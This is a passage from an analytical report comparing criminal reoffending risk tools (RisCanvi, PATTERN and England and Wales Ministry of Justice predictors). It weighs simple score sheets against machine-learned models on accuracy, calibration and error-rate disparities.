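As a remedy, they propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the 78 rules produces, so that someone would be predicted to reoffend only if every rule agreed. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused, and describe the method as a built-in appeal for people who cannot contest the scoring rule because they cannot see it. The table shows the results for the 2019 releases. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders correctly identified and the share of non-reoffenders correctly identified, so guessing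 scores 50 percent.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, version in use | 55% | 5% | 84% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 71% | 47% | 12% |
| Simple scoring rules | 70% | 43% | 17% |
| Lowest score from 78 simple rules | 71% | 28% | 31% |

Compared with the ordinary simple rules, the lowest-score policy would have wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people and missed about 75 more people who reoffended. Deciding whether that trade-off is acceptable is a policy choice, like choosing a cut point.

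Part of the benefit may come simply from lowering scores. The training data contained too many reoffenders, so the models predicted too much reoffending, and any method that lowered scores would have corrected some of it. Singh and Castillo compared their policy with combining the models, choosing one at random and taking the highest score, but not with raising the threshold of a single rule. The policy also depends on how many models are in the pool, because adding a model can lower a person's score but never raise it. An agency would therefore have to fix the pool in advance.

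### Published tests in England and Wales

The Ministry of Justice for England and Wales has retested all the reoffending predictors it had in use. It checked each tool's calibration, which is whether the predicted reoffending rate for a group of people matches the actual rate. If a well-calibrated tool gives 100 people a 30 percent chance of reoffending, about 30 of them should reoffend. The Ministry also checked how well each tool separates people at high risk from people at low risk, which the AUC measures.

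PATTERN's score sheet gives no probability, so nobody can test it in quite this way. When a model gives each person a percentage, its prediction is more precise and reviewers can check it. The Ministry of Justice published tables of predicted and actual reoffending by outcome, tool and subgroup, alongside two-year reoffending rates for cases that started between July and December 2018.

Not every tool held up when retested. A further Ministry of Justice paper examines why the tool for predicting sexual reoffending had become less accurate and how to fix it. But Setchi and colleagues report that a 2024 review found the predictor of serious non-sexual violence still performed well. These results support testing each tool separately, because a good average across tools could hide one that had declined.

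### The case for simple score sheets

The strongest evidence for simple sheets is the Catalan comparison. An outside audit in 2024 had recommended replacing RisCanvi's logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees. On the training data, the trees had a balanced accuracy of 78 percent, against 76 for the simple rules. On the 2019 releases, the difference shrank to less than 1 point (70.7 against 70.0). The trees also had a larger gap in false positive rates between groups (11 points against 2.5), though that comparison is less certain because it included so few people. Singh and Castillo conclude that the results undermine the case for the more complex model.

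The version of RisCanvi in use did much worse than either, but it is also a simple model, so the gap is not evidence against simplicity. Its training data were old and scarce. It also predicted reoffending for very few people, so a strict threshold may account for some of its low balanced accuracy.

In 2019 the Department of Justice reported that most risk tools gave every item equal weight and that weighting the items improves accuracy. Yet PATTERN's four separate tools, which use machine-learned weights, raised the AUC by only .01 to .03 over the older BRAVO-R. The later reviews tested only the rounded score sheet, not the boosted model behind it, so they do not show how much the rounding reduced accuracy. The Institute could measure this with little work by running both on the same releases.

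If a scoring sheet is nearly as accurate as a machine-learned model, the sheet's other advantages should decide the choice. Prisoners can see how to lower their scores, and outsiders can find design faults without anyone's permission. But a simple sheet can still be wrong, and the Bureau used a readable one with faulty weights for more than two years.

### The case for complex models

Supporters of complex models can argue that the Catalan test put them at a disadvantage, because it used 43 inputs that RisCanvi's designers had chosen in 2009, and a flexible method has more to gain from richer data. Setchi and colleagues worked with far more variables and concluded that newer methods could bring some improvement. Some of the gain came from better information, such as incidents in custody and new summaries of criminal history, which could also improve a simple tool. PATTERN already counts incident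 reports. However, records from two local police forces, which covered 8.7 percent of the people studied, added no significant value.

Small gains in accuracy also affect many people. Among the men released in fiscal 2019 who did not reoffend, each percentage point cut from the general tool's false positive rate would have kept 187 out of the higher risk group. A flexible model can also correct PATTERN's assumption that risk falls by the same amount at each step in age.

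The RisCanvi study weakens another argument for complex models, that they are fairer. Singh and Castillo found simple rules that were almost as accurate as the best one and whose error rates differed by at most about 5 points between any two groups on the 2019 releases. If equally accurate versions of PATTERN with smaller disparities exist, the Act's instruction to reduce disparities as far as possible is a strong argument for finding and using one. The search would have to target differential prediction, which the Act's comparison measures, rather than the differences in error rates that Singh and Castillo reduced.

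Explainable boosting machines offer a middle course. After testing three kinds of model, Setchi and colleagues suggested that the Ministry consider them for its future tools. The method fits a separate curve for each variable, and sometimes for a pair of variables, then adds the results. If the model leaves out the pairs, an agency could print the curves as a long score sheet, with unequal steps where the data support them. A prisoner could still add up his own score, but with 40 variables instead of 15, he and the auditors would have more entries to check.
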